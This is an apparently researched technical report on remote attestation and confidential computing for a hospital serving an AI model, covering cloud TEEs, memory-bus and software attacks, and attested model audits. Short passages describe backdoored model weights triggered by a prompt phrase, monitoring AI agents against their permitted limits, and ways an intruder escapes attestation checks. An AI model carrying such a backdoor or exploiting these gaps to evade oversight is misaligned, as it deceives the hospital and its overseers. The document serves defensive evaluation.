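AWS's *AMD SEV-SNP for Amazon EC2 instances* lists M6a, C6a and R6a as the instance families that support SEV-SNP. None of them has a GPU, so the hospital could use one only for a model small enough to run on an ordinary processor. The customer has to turn SEV-SNP on at launch and can't use Nitro Enclaves alongside it. On servers shared with other customers, AWS offers it only in Ohio and Ireland, for an extra 10 per cent of the normal hourly rate. A customer can also rent a whole server, called a Dedicated Host, in any commercial region and use SEV-SNP there at no extra charge.

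According to AWS's *Attest an Amazon EC2 instance with AMD SEV-SNP*, the processor on a Dedicated Host signs reports with a key unique to that chip. On shared servers, it signs with a key that AMD issued for AWS as a company, which lets AWS move workloads between servers. Both keys have certificates that lead back to AMD's root certificate.

AWS's instructions have the user run the checking tool on the instance itself. An altered instance could fake the tool's success messages, so the hospital should check the report on its own computer, with a root certificate it downloaded from AMD.

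The verifier also needs an expected launch measurement. On EC2 it can calculate one, because AWS publishes the source code of its boot firmware and builds the firmware reproducibly with Nix. A separate tool calculates the measurement from the finished firmware and the number of virtual processors.

### A measurement that stops at the firmware

On EC2, the launch measurement covers only the firmware, which then starts whatever boot program is on the disk. If the developer replaces the approved image with one that copies patient notes, the processor still starts the same firmware, signs the same measurement and protects the new software's memory from Amazon.

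Changing the Secure Boot settings on an EC2 instance with SEV-SNP does not change the processor's measurement, because the firmware loads these settings after the processor has finished measuring. Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SoK*, a comparison of the three largest clouds.

In *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)*, Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues (2026) describe four levels of evidence: the processor, the firmware, the operating system's kernel, and all other software. The program that handles patient notes is at the fourth level, but they say that confidential virtual machines in their most basic form mainly prove the first two.

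One way to reach the higher levels is to put hashes of the kernel, the initrd and the command line in a table inside the firmware before launch. The launch measurement then covers all three. If the command line contains a dm-verity root hash, the measurement also covers the root file system. But the provider has to support this, and EC2 doesn't let customers supply their own firmware.

The alternative is to measure each later stage as it starts. TDX can record these measurements in its runtime registers. SEV-SNP has no such registers, so it needs a virtual TPM, and the value of the evidence then depends on who runs that TPM.

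Customers can turn on NitroTPM for an EC2 instance with SEV-SNP, but NitroTPM runs outside the confidential virtual machine. The hospital would therefore have AMD's signature for the memory protection and the firmware, but only Amazon's for the image. This is still better than NitroTPM alone, because a hypervisor reading an approved image's memory would get encrypted data, so a dishonest Amazon would have to start a different image and sign a false PCR4 value for it.

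### Google Cloud and Azure

Azure puts the virtual TPM inside the confidential virtual machine, where the hypervisor can't change the PCR values. A paravisor, a layer of Microsoft software with more privileges than the customer's operating system, emulates the TPM. AMD's report contains a hash that covers the virtual TPM's signing key, so a verifier can link the PCR values to AMD's signature.

The hospital has to trust the paravisor instead. When Eisoldt and colleagues examined Azure in early 2025, its paravisor was closed source, so outsiders couldn't rebuild it to check what code its measurement represented, though Microsoft was developing an open-source version, OpenHCL. The paravisor also fetched AMD's report only once, at startup, so the hospital couldn't put its own nonce in that report and had to rely on the virtual TPM for fresh evidence.

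These differences affect the hospital's software too. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) notes that Trustee, an open-source verifier, treats AMD evidence delivered through Azure's virtual TPM as a separate platform from AMD evidence taken directly from the processor. A verifier written for EC2 therefore wouldn't automatically work on Azure.

Google Cloud lets a confidential virtual machine request reports directly from the processor, but the machine's boot firmware was closed source, and customers had to compare its measurement with values Google published. Eisoldt and colleagues found no information on how Google's virtual TPM worked and assumed that it ran outside the protected machine.

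Google's TDX machines give better evidence about the operating system, because Intel's signature covers the runtime registers. But Google's firmware records the boot measurements in those registers, so the customer has to trust it to record them correctly. The position in March 2025 was as follows:

| Service | Can outsiders rebuild the boot firmware? | Evidence about the operating system |
|---|---|---|
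| EC2 with SEV-SNP | Yes | NitroTPM, outside the protected machine |
| Azure with SEV-SNP | No | Virtual TPM in Microsoft's paravisor, inside the protected machine |
| Google Cloud with SEV-SNP | No | Google's virtual TPM, probably outside the protected machine |
| Google Cloud with TDX | No | TDX runtime registers, filled by Google's firmware |

Eisoldt and colleagues conclude that every service they studied still requires customers to trust the provider, and that this, strictly speaking, makes the services superfluous. The first conclusion is sound, but the second goes too far, because an employee who controls only the hypervisor still can't read the notes. A provider that wanted to hide a back door in its firmware would also have to put it in code that the processor measures, which would change the measurement.

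### Attacks through the memory slots

In 2025, researchers published several attacks in which the attacker opens the server and fits a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces two of these attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, to the way current processors encrypt memory. If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted result is the same both times. An attacker can therefore recognise repeated values or put old encrypted data back.

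TEE.fail works on servers with DDR5, the newer type of memory. It records encrypted memory traffic and uses repetitions in it to work out secrets. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the equipment cost less than $1,000. The researchers extracted keys from both TDX and SEV-SNP, including attestation keys from fully updated machines. With these keys, they could also run AI workloads without protection and still pass the check for NVIDIA's confidential mode.

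Battering RAM uses a cheap interposer for the older DDR4 memory to make two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so an attacker can reach protected data through the second address. A third attack, WireTap, broke SGX on servers by monitoring the memory bus. Attacks on SGX also threaten TDX, because an SGX enclave signs TDX reports.

The chip makers don't plan to fix this. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says SEV-SNP was never meant to stop physical attacks, and SC Media reports that Intel doesn't plan mitigations either. A proper fix would need new encryption hardware. *TEE Anchor* notes that Intel once sold consumer processors whose encryption changed with every write, but discontinued the technology partly because of its performance.

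These attacks have little bearing on NitroTPM evidence. The Nitro Hypervisor signs NitroTPM documents, and its certificate chains to Amazon's root, so a stolen Intel or AMD key can't forge one. Amazon also controls the hypervisor, so it wouldn't need an interposer to attack an ordinary instance. An outsider using an interposer would have to enter an Amazon data centre and open the right server.

Physical attacks matter more for SEV-SNP on EC2, because the hospital would choose it to keep Amazon out, and Amazon's staff can open the servers. The EC2 processors that support SEV-SNP use DDR4 memory, so Battering RAM is the attack that most closely matches this setup.

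### Attacks through software

In May 2026, Shen and Qin showed that an attacker could extract the root seed from an AMD Milan processor, the first generation with SEV-SNP, without opening the server. The attacker needs full control of the host and the ability to replace its motherboard firmware, which server management tools can provide. The attack combines a flaw that AMD disclosed in 2021 with missing write protection for the part of the chip that stores the seed.

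Anyone with s₂₅₅ can calculate the seeds for all firmware versions, so the hospital can't protect itself by insisting on the latest one. AMD published guidance on the first part of the attack but said the second part needed no action, because an attacker would first have to exploit the known flaw. That is a weak answer, since AMD introduced versioned keys to stop a flaw in old firmware from undermining reports from newer firmware.

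AWS lists Milan as the processor it currently supports for SEV-SNP attestation. The SEV-SNP machines that *Performance Study of Serverless Workloads in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) tested on Google Cloud also used Milan. Shen and Qin worked on their own server and did not attack a cloud. EC2 customers have no ordinary way to replace a host's firmware, but Amazon can, so the hospital can't treat AMD's signature on EC2 as fully independent of Amazon.

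Shen and Qin also list several software attacks that updates can address. In RMPocalypse and Fabricked, for example, a malicious hypervisor interferes while the processor sets up its memory protection. AMD released updates for such attacks that raise the version numbers in the report, so a verifier can reject machines that lack the updates. On EC2, AWS updates a Dedicated Host's firmware when the customer allocates the host, so to get a later fix, the customer has to release it and allocate a new one.

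TDX depends on a large body of software too. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) reports on a joint review by Google and Intel. Google's engineers had the source code of TDX module 1.5 and a server for testing attacks, so their review was more thorough than NCC Group's design review of Nitro. The engineers found one vulnerability that let a hypervisor take over a confidential virtual machine completely, and four that leaked the TDX module's own memory. SecurityWeek counts another 35 bugs, weaknesses and possible improvements.

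The review concentrated on new features such as live migration, which moves a running virtual machine to another server. Version 1.5 had added 34,862 lines of code to the module. Intel fixed all five vulnerabilities before the report came out in February 2026, and Google found no evidence that anyone had exploited them against its customers. The reviewers did not examine the SGX enclave that signs TDX reports, or attacks that infer secrets from patterns of memory access. In August, Intel (2026) announced more flaws in the TDX module in an advisory it rated as high severity.

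None of these flaws affects NitroTPM, which doesn't use the TDX module. A hospital that relies on TDX has to check the module's version in each report and raise the minimum it accepts after each security fix.

Another customer can also be the attacker. VUSec, a security research group in Amsterdam, combined two processor weaknesses known since 2018 in an attack called L1TF Reloaded. The attacker rents a virtual machine on the same physical server as the victim, and that server must have an affected older processor. On Google Cloud, the researchers read the private key of a web server in another virtual machine. Their paper, *Rain* (2026), reports that the attack took 15 hours on average.

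The same attack reached only non-sensitive host data on AWS, according to CyberScoop. The researchers used servers reserved for their own tests to avoid exposing real customers' data. Google paid them more than $150,000, and both companies patched the problem.

Saidi says in *Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded* that customers' data on Nitro was not at risk. VUSec also found no direct risk to customer data on AWS in its disclosure report, but said the attack weakened the system's security. Amazon funded part of the research.

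Unlike the other attacks, this one was tried directly on the Nitro System, with encouraging results. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* says that customers' instances never share a processor core's fastest caches or run on its threads at the same time, which rules out leaks that depend on such sharing. Like any test by a customer, the attack does not show what Amazon itself could read.

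### Proving where the processor is

A stolen attestation key can be used to sign reports anywhere. A dishonest developer could buy a server, fit an interposer in its own office and extract the key. The developer could then sign reports describing the approved software while running a program that copies patient notes. The hospital would see valid certificates from Intel and might believe that the machine was in a well-known cloud.

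To rule this out, the hospital needs a data centre owner it trusts, and evidence that the machine is in that owner's building. *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations vouch for machines. Rezabek and colleagues propose a "Proof of Cloud", which combines a TDX report with evidence from a TPM that the cloud provider has certified. For an ordinary rented machine, the check works as follows:

1. The verifier sends a request to the confidential virtual machine.
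2. The machine gets a signed TDX report, and a quote from the provider's virtual TPM.
3. The machine or the verifier compares the two sets of measurements. PCRs 1 and 7 correspond to the first runtime register, PCRs 2 to 5 to the second, and PCRs 8 to 15 to the third.
4. If they agree, the provider's certificate identifies the cloud.

The TPM and TDX may group the measurements differently, so software in the machine may have to recalculate them from the TPM's log before comparing the two sets.

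A mismatch shows that the quote came from a machine that booted different software. But a match doesn't by itself prove that both pieces of evidence came from the same machine, because the developer could boot the same image in its office and in the cloud. Rezabek and colleagues don't count relaying a quote from another machine as a threat in this setting, because the provider runs the host. They accept that the evidence here depends more on the provider's integrity than on hardware.

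Their second version is for a customer who rents a whole server and installs its own hypervisor. Intel's TXT feature records measurements of the host's software in PCRs 17 and 18 of the server's physical TPM. That TPM releases the virtual TPM's signing key only if those measurements are correct. The confidential virtual machine puts a hash of the matching public key in its TDX report, which links Intel's evidence to the provider's certificate for the physical TPM. Rezabek and colleagues built this version on Google Cloud and proved, in a formal model, that it resists relay attacks by someone who controls the host's software.

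The proof holds only if nobody tampers with the hardware and the provider certifies only TPMs in its own data centres. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a provider has good economic reasons to behave well, since it would lose more in reputation and revenue by attacking its own servers than it could gain. This argument is persuasive if the motive for an attack is profit, but less so if a government secretly orders the provider to help. If the TPM evidence fails, the hospital still has the ordinary protection of TDX.

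The scheme doesn't yet work with SEV-SNP, which lacks runtime registers. On EC2's shared servers, a signature from the key that AMD issued for AWS indicates location more roughly. A server in the developer's office can't produce that signature unless the key has leaked.

### Choosing between the three

If the hospital's model needs a GPU on EC2, NitroTPM is the only documented choice of the three. A smaller model can run on an instance with both SEV-SNP and NitroTPM. NitroTPM matters more if the hospital mainly distrusts the developer, because it covers the image. If the hospital's main concern is Amazon, SEV-SNP on Milan processors is a weak defence. TDX on another cloud offers a stronger one, if the hospital can check the firmware and trusts whoever has custody of the server.

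| | NitroTPM | SEV-SNP | TDX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Nitro Hypervisor | AMD's Secure Processor | Intel's SGX enclave |
| Where the certificates lead | Amazon | AMD | Intel |
| What the evidence measures | The UKI, outside boot parameters and Secure Boot policy; with an attestable AMI, the whole root file system | Initial memory and processor state, which usually means only the firmware | The firmware at launch, then the kernel, boot parameters and later software |
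| Which attacker it excludes | The customer's own administrators, if the image has no way in | A malicious hypervisor and its operators | A malicious hypervisor and its operators |
| Which attacker remains | Anyone who controls the Nitro Hypervisor, including Amazon | Anyone who can fit an interposer; on Milan, also anyone who can replace the host's firmware | Anyone who can fit an interposer |

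## What can go wrong on a machine that passes every check?

Suppose the cloud provider is honest, nobody has opened the server, and every measurement matches an image that reviewers have approved. The hospital then has evidence that the machine started from the approved image, but not that only trusted software is running on it now. Since startup, an intruder may have taken over a program, or the program may have loaded code from elsewhere. The developer may also be running a second, unattested machine, and the approved model may give bad answers.

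### A break-in that changes no register

Suppose the approved model server has a bug in the code that reads incoming requests, and an attacker uses it to run their own code in the server. That code exists only in memory. The firmware measured the UKI at boot and won't measure it again until the next one, so PCR4, PCR7 and PCR12 keep their values. The disk hasn't changed either, so dm-verity detects no error.

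A common recommendation is to request new attestation documents at regular intervals. Educative's *How EC2 instance attestation replaces implied trust* (2026) presents this as a way to find instances whose kernel or boot files were compromised after launch, and to quarantine them automatically. But a new document only puts a new signature on the measurements from the last boot:

| What happens after boot | New document before a restart | New document after a restart |
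|---|---|---|
| An attacker's code runs in memory | Matches | Matches, and the code is gone |
| An intruder changes a settings file in the in-memory overlay | Matches | Matches, and the approved file is back |
| An intruder replaces the UKI on the disk | Matches | PCR4 differs |
| The developer substitutes an instance with a different image | PCR4 differs | PCR4 differs |

Re-attesting still helps the hospital detect a substituted machine and stop using one whose image it no longer approves. It doesn't detect a break-in on a running machine, and it detects replaced boot files only after the machine restarts.

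An intruder may even be able to use attestation to obtain the data key. Code with access to the virtual TPM can request a genuine attestation document that contains the intruder's own public key. With the instance's AWS credentials, the intruder can then ask KMS for the data key, and KMS will release it because the PCR values are correct. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) limits a similar risk by letting only one background program use the TPM. SELinux, a Linux access-control system, enforces this rule, but only while the kernel is intact.

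An intruder with full control of the operating system may also be able to replace the kernel using kexec, a Linux feature that starts a new kernel without going back through the firmware. The IMA documentation's *IMA and EVM Concepts* points out that kexec doesn't reset the TPM's registers. PCR4 could therefore still match the approved UKI while a different kernel is running. The builder of an attestable image should disable kexec, and reviewers should check that it is disabled.

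### Limiting and detecting a break-in

Regular restarts protect better against an attacker than regular attestation. If the image keeps all its writes in memory, a restart removes the attacker's code and restores the approved files. The machine then has to reload the model, which takes 32 seconds for a 64 GB model read at 2 GB per second, and another machine has to handle requests in the meantime. A restart doesn't fix the bug, so the attacker can return until the developer does. It also can't retrieve notes the attacker has already copied.

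The developer can also limit what a break-in exposes by running the code that reads requests in a separate process that has no access to the TPM, the weights or other users' notes. This takes engineering work and slows requests slightly, but it helps even against bugs nobody has found yet.

Control-flow attestation tries to detect the break-in itself. As *GuaranTEE* (2022) explains, the verifier first works out every permitted path through a program. A simple model server, for example, might read a request, check it, run the model and reply. The machine records the path the program takes and sends it to the verifier. If the program jumps from reading a request to code that should never follow it, the recorded path won't match any of the permitted ones.

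These records grow quickly. Early systems sent a single hash of the whole path, but *Boosting Device Utilization in Control Flow Auditing* (2026) notes that recovering a long path from its hash is infeasible, so most recent systems send the full log. Some also pause the program until the verifier confirms that it trusts the log. A busy model server would produce an enormous log, and the pauses would slow it too much. The method can also miss a bug that makes the server return too much of its memory, because the program may take only permitted steps while doing so.

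Another approach is to inspect the kernel in memory. *LKIM* (Pendergrass and McGill, 2013) describes a tool from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and the US National Security Agency that checks whether a running Linux kernel still behaves consistently with its original definition, without needing a list of known malware. The tool can preserve the confidence that reviewers gained by studying the code, but it can't show that the code has no exploitable bugs.

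ADMIN Magazine's *Detecting system compromise* gives an example of what such a tool might inspect. For each open file, the kernel keeps pointers to the functions that read, write or delete it. An intruder who redirected one of these pointers could intercept the data without changing any file. But the pointers legitimately differ between devices, so the verifier needs to know which values are acceptable. The magazine says judging such reports could be "a daunting challenge".

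Invary's *Continuous Remote Attestation for the AI Era* describes a framework, written with the research organisation MITRE, that separates evidence about the platform, the software image and the running system. Invary sells tools for checking the running system, so it has an interest in promoting that kind of evidence. The distinction is still useful when a supplier offers "continuous attestation", because collecting the same boot measurements every minute tells the hospital nothing about the running system.

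### Code and settings that arrive after boot

Approved software can change its behaviour without a break-in. Suppose the model server downloads a summary-formatting plug-in at startup. PCR4 covers the code that downloads the plug-in, but not the plug-in itself. If the developer replaces the plug-in with one that copies notes, the machine still passes the hospital's check.

The simplest fix is to put every script, plug-in and security setting in the image, or to include a hash of each, as with model weights. Every change then needs a new build and review. If the files change too often for this, runtime measurement can record them instead.

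Linux can record file hashes in a log and in PCR10 using its integrity measurement architecture (IMA). This gives an outsider a record, much like measured boot. A policy decides which files IMA covers, and IMA normally skips contents it has already measured. IMA also has an appraisal mode, which blocks a file locally if its hash or signature is wrong, much like secure boot.

An approved program can also extend a register itself. Suppose it loads three files with hashes a, b and c, always in that order, and extends an unused register with each hash before using the file. The final value is

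H(H(H(0 || a) || b) || c)

The hospital can calculate this in advance and compare it with the register, without reading a log. Reviewers must confirm that the program measures every file before using it and uses the same bytes it measured.

On Intel TDX, the runtime registers can serve the same purpose. Linux kernel documentation (2025) describes an interface, added in Linux 6.16, that lets software extend one of the four registers by writing a 48-byte value to a special file. The launch measurement is read-only. Intel has also modified IMA to extend a TDX register instead of PCR10, which ties the file log to the processor's signature, but it warned that this code might not become part of the standard kernel.

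*Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) reports no noticeable slowdown in compiling a Linux kernel while IMA measured every program that ran and every file that the administrator's account read. Keylime, an open-source verifier that checks IMA logs regularly, could detect a forbidden file in under a second and then revoke the machine's network and disk keys.

IMA still has several blind spots. It hashes a file when a program first accesses it, so it misses later changes to the copy in memory. Its built-in measurement policy also skips tmpfs, an in-memory file system. A plug-in downloaded to such a file system could go unmeasured, so the builder of an attestable image needs to write and test a stricter policy. *PDRIMA* (2025) adds that IMA and its extensions depend on a correct kernel. An intruder who controls the kernel can stop IMA from recording new measurements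 but can't remove earlier ones from the register.

### Why a long log is hard to judge

The IMA documentation's *IMA Policy* estimates that a machine might have 5,000 log entries after booting and 100,000 later. At about 300 bytes per entry, the log would grow from 1.5 MB to 30 MB. If the policy covers files that change constantly, the log can reach millions of entries. A verifier can save the last state it checked and process only the new entries, so the log's size is often manageable, but deciding what the entries mean is harder.

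For each entry, the verifier needs to know whether the hash belongs to an acceptable file. It can have a list of approved programs and libraries, but the list can't include future versions of a database or log file. The verifier also can't recover a file's contents from its hash, so an unfamiliar hash could come from an urgent security update, a harmless new setting or a program that steals notes.

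Sasaki and colleagues describe experiments by Ruffin and colleagues in which Keylime checked IMA logs. Unexpected operating-system updates caused false alarms, and five vulnerabilities let attackers avoid detection. Policies that update automatically can reduce these problems, but the hospital then has to trust the process that updates them.

AI software makes the approved list harder to maintain. *rApp/xApp Attestation* (2026), which studies applications that control mobile networks, finds that memory and settings can change legitimately as the software runs, particularly in applications that use machine learning. An attacker can also leave the measured code unchanged and run malicious code outside it. Checking took milliseconds in the prototype, so the main difficulty is deciding what counts as normal.

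Keylime's *Attestation Security* warns that any program on the machine can extend the TPM's registers and add entries to the log. An IMA log can therefore show that the kernel measured a file at some point, but can't guarantee the file's current state. Keylime's security claims also don't cover attacks that exploit a badly written policy. If the hospital's policy exempts the plug-in directory from checks, Keylime can apply the policy correctly and still approve the machine.

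### Blocking unknown code

Blocking unapproved code avoids the need to interpret it later. *PS-UIE* (Mao and Chang, 2026) decides what to block in a protected layer of an AMD confidential virtual machine, above the ordinary kernel. Before the kernel runs a program, loads a library or makes existing memory executable, it sends a request to this layer, which hashes the code and allows it only if the policy does.

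By default, the system also won't run code from memory that doesn't come from a file. This blocks one common way of running injected code, but also blocks programs that generate machine code as they run, which some AI software does. An attacker might still misuse code already in an approved program. The design also relies on the ordinary kernel to send every request accurately.

Hashing large programs makes them slow to start. A 4 KB program took 1.11 times as long to start as usual, and a 1 MB program took 9.19 times as long. The delay may matter less for a model server that starts once a day than for a service that constantly launches new programs.

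If the hospital can't approve every plug-in, it can restrict what plug-ins can do. In the system built by Thijsman and colleagues, the participants agree on a manifest before sending any data. It lists the permitted components, the data each may read and the outputs each may produce. The virtual machine locks the manifest and signs it with a key that AMD's attestation report covers. A program then checks the permissions each new component requests and rejects any that exceeds what the manifest allows.

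The components run in WebAssembly, a format that isolates programs from one another. On an ordinary virtual machine, WebAssembly made a small image-recognition test 12.1 per cent slower. Database insertions and single-row reads ran at about half speed, while sequential memory reads were no slower. How much a real plug-in slows down therefore depends heavily on how it uses memory. Developers may also have to rewrite existing plug-ins, since WebAssembly supports some programming languages better than others.

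### Machines that nobody attests

An attestation document describes only one instance. The developer could run ten machines from the approved image and an eleventh from an image that stores every note, then present valid attestation documents for the ten and none for the eleventh.

If the hospital encrypts the notes to a key from an attested machine, the eleventh machine can't read them unless the approved software forwards them in readable form. The same defence works against relay attacks. It requires the hospital to have software that checks the evidence, and the developer can no longer read requests on ordinary servers for tasks such as filtering or finding faults.

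Customers of ordinary AI services don't usually have this option. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that the main APIs from Google, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer attested inference. According to the paper, the underlying technology is ready for production, and suppliers could comply if a regulator required them to offer attested inference within two to three years.

The hospital may also want to know that each answer came from an attested machine. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) describes proof of execution, in which a device signs a statement that a particular function received a given input, ran to completion and produced a given output. If the attested machine sent such a statement with each summary, the hospital could reject any summary that arrived without one. The statement wouldn't show whether the developer had also processed the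 same note elsewhere.

Issuing receipts can become a bottleneck if each one needs its own hardware report. Thijsman and colleagues found that an AMD processor took about 4.4 milliseconds per report and handled requests one at a time, so when ten arrived together, the last took about 44 milliseconds. An attested machine can avoid the queue by creating a signing key, putting the public key in one report and signing each receipt itself.

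Proving where the weights run is harder, because the developer may already have unencrypted copies. If the developer promises a regulator that a dangerous model will run only on machines with approved safeguards, evidence from a thousand such machines doesn't rule out that the model is also running on one without them.

The developer could keep the weights encrypted and release their key only to attested machines. A complete log of key releases would then list every machine that had received the key. But the log would prove which machines could read the weights only if no readable copy had ever left the protected system, including during training, testing and backup. The developer would have to attest all the machines used in those stages, which is far more expensive than attesting only the ones that serve users.

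An outside inspector could instead compare the attested machines with the cloud provider's billing records and the developer's inventory of its own hardware. Keylime suggests a database that links each machine to its TPM key, which would help the inspector identify the attested machines. The inspector would still need access to commercially sensitive records and could miss a machine rented under another name or from another provider.

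### The approved model can still behave badly

A matching digest identifies a model but doesn't measure the quality of its answers. If the approved model confuses two medicines, it will make the same mistake on a machine that passes every check. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes running a grant-evaluation system in a TEE. An applicant can use the evidence to check whether the system started with the approved software, but not whether its scores are fair.

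The approved weights may also contain a backdoor. Someone who tampers with a model's training can make it behave normally until a particular phrase appears in a prompt. If reviewers miss the backdoor, they will approve the altered model's digest, and every later check will confirm that this model is running. Testing before approval can find errors and some backdoors, but it takes time and expertise, and no practical set of tests covers every possible prompt. For decisions about treatment, the hospital also needs a doctor to check the answers, which reduces the time the model saves.

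A person can misuse a sound model through its ordinary interface. A hospital employee with a valid login might ask for a summary of a neighbour's medical record, and the machine would produce it as designed. The hospital can restrict employees to their own patients, limit the number of requests and log who asked for what. These controls can delay staff in an emergency, and the log is itself sensitive.

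AI agents need closer control because they choose actions as well as write text. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes a system called AEGIS for agents on supercomputers. AEGIS derives limits from the job an agent is allowed to do, then attests whether the agent's observed actions stay within them. It also looks for suspicious combinations of actions by several agents. This works only if someone defines the limits correctly and the monitor observes enough of each agent's activity to check it. An agent that stays within its limits can still reach a wrong conclusion.

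A component with permission to send a result can still send an unsafe one. Thijsman and colleagues acknowledge that their manifest controls which outputs a component may use, but not what the component puts in them. A malicious plug-in with permission to write a summary could hide another patient's details in it. The hospital can't recall a summary after sending it, but a filter could inspect each one before release, with some delay and false alarms.

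## What does attested hardware add to the auditing of AI models?

A digest can identify the model that summarises the hospital's notes, but someone still has to test that model. An independent auditor usually does this with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a method for scoring the answers. The score is useful to the hospital only if the developer serves customers the model that the auditor tested.

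When a model is secret, its developer doesn't want to give the auditor the weights, which were expensive to train and which others could copy or misuse. The auditor, in turn, wants to keep the test questions from the developer, who could train a model on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls this a mutual privacy problem, since each side needs information that the other wants to keep private.

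An auditor who tests a model through the developer's API sends every question in readable form. The developer can promise not to store the questions, but the auditor cannot check, and a leak may be accidental. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark questions in about half of the 31 models it examined.

### A signed score for a small model

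Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a protocol that protects both sides' secrets and also ties the score to the model in service. (The similarly named *Attestable Audit* is a later and separate paper.) Before it starts, the auditor and a regulator agree on the audit code and the questions. The protocol then has three steps:

1. **Prepare.** The developer sends its encrypted model, M, to a TEE. The TEE makes a smaller version, M_q, by storing each weight in fewer bits, which engineers call quantisation. It signs the hashes of both versions, so outsiders can see that M_q came from M. The developer can skip this step if M already fits in the TEE used for the audit.
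2. **Audit.** The developer sends the encrypted M_q to a fresh TEE, and the auditor sends the encrypted code and questions. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox and publishes a single overall result, R, in a transparency log. A signed attestation links R to the hashes of the model and the audit.
3. **Use.** Another TEE fetches these attestations and loads the developer's model, but shuts down if the model's hash doesn't match. A user can then send it encrypted prompts.

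For each prompt p and reply x, the last TEE signs a statement covering

H(M) || p || x || R

If an audited model gave the hospital a dangerous summary, the hospital could use this statement to prove to the regulator that the model with that score produced the summary.

Limiting the audit to one overall result protects the weights. The auditor's code runs next to the model, so a dishonest auditor could try to hide part of the weights in the code's output. A model with 8 billion 4-bit weights takes up 32 billion bits, so copying it all out at 64 bits per audit would take 500 million audits. An audit that released full transcripts would need much closer checks.

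A real system would need to address two details. The protocol's pseudocode signs the hashes of the model and the audit but omits R, although the text says the attestation covers it. Without R in the signed data, someone could publish a genuine attestation next to a false score. The threat model also excludes attacks that block communication, so a developer that controls the network could stop a bad result from reaching the log, then try again with another version of the model.

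### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on a Nitro Enclave, which can't use a GPU. They tested a 4-bit quantised version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly published model, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: multiple-choice questions, news articles to summarise, and user messages that included attempts to provoke toxic replies. For comparison, they ran the same prompts on ordinary processors and on a GPU, where the model kept its 16-bit weights.

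| | Enclave, 4 cores | Plain processor, 4 cores | Plain processor, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Correct multiple-choice answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries (0 to 1) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
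| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The median summary had 38 tokens (words or parts of words), so 500 summaries of that length contain 19,000. At the speeds in the table, generating them takes nearly three hours in the enclave and about a minute and a half on the GPU.

The paper reports that its prototype costs 21.7 times as much as GPU inference, but that ratio matches the plain four-core processor, which costs $2.61 compared with $0.12 for the GPU. The enclave costs $5.80, about 48 times as much as the GPU. Most of the difference comes from not using a GPU. The enclave ran only about 10 per cent slower than the plain processor with the same number of cores, but it cost more because it needs a larger instance, some of whose resources stay with the parent system.

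Schnabl and colleagues expected a version on confidential GPUs to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) later put the slowdown from NVIDIA's confidential mode at only about 5 to 7 per cent for ordinary production use. Their employer, Tinfoil, sells confidential computing, but overhead is no longer a strong argument against attested audits where this mode is available.

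The version in the enclave answered 51.4 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 58.9 per cent for the 16-bit version. The paper attributes the difference to lower precision and a lower limit on text length. The protocol lets a developer audit M_q and then serve M, on the assumption that one approximates the other. The signatures prove that M_q came from M, but they can't prove that the two behave alike. In an audit for dangerous abilities, the smaller version might fail at a task that the full model can do. The hospital should therefore ask for an audit of the exact version it will use.

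The toxicity scores are too close to distinguish the two versions, with 12 toxic replies out of 500 in the enclave and 13 on the GPU.

Everyone who relies on the prototype has to trust AWS, which signs the attestation. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on TEEs from several manufacturers, so that each reader can choose which signature to trust. Repeating the audit makes a false score harder to produce but puts the weights and the questions at greater risk, because one broken TEE is enough to leak them.

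### Testing Gemini without showing Google the questions

The prototype had no real secrets to protect, since both Llama and the benchmarks were public. The same was true of a 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, which tested GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a public biology dataset. In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced a trial in which both the model and the questions were confidential. Six groups contributed:

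| Organisation | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | The weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the software that runs it |
| Google Cloud | Confidential Space, a service for running attested software, on a machine with Intel TDX and one NVIDIA H100 |
| OpenMined, a non-profit | PySyft, the software that coordinates the two sides |
| MLCommons, a benchmarking group | Prompts from the unreleased reserve of its AILuminate safety benchmark |
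| AVERI, an AI auditing institute | The first evaluation, using the MLCommons prompts |
| Singapore's AI Safety Institute | The second evaluation, using its own prompts about content that is harmful in Singapore |

The MLCommons prompts, which no model had ever processed, covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI's staff encrypted the prompts, then decrypted and judged the replies. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or replies.

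In Trask and colleagues' procedure, one side rents the machine, and both sides check its attestation before uploading anything. The renter can switch the machine off but has no other special powers. Each side can supply a mock version of its model or benchmark so that the other can write code that fits it. PySyft runs the final code only after both sides approve it.

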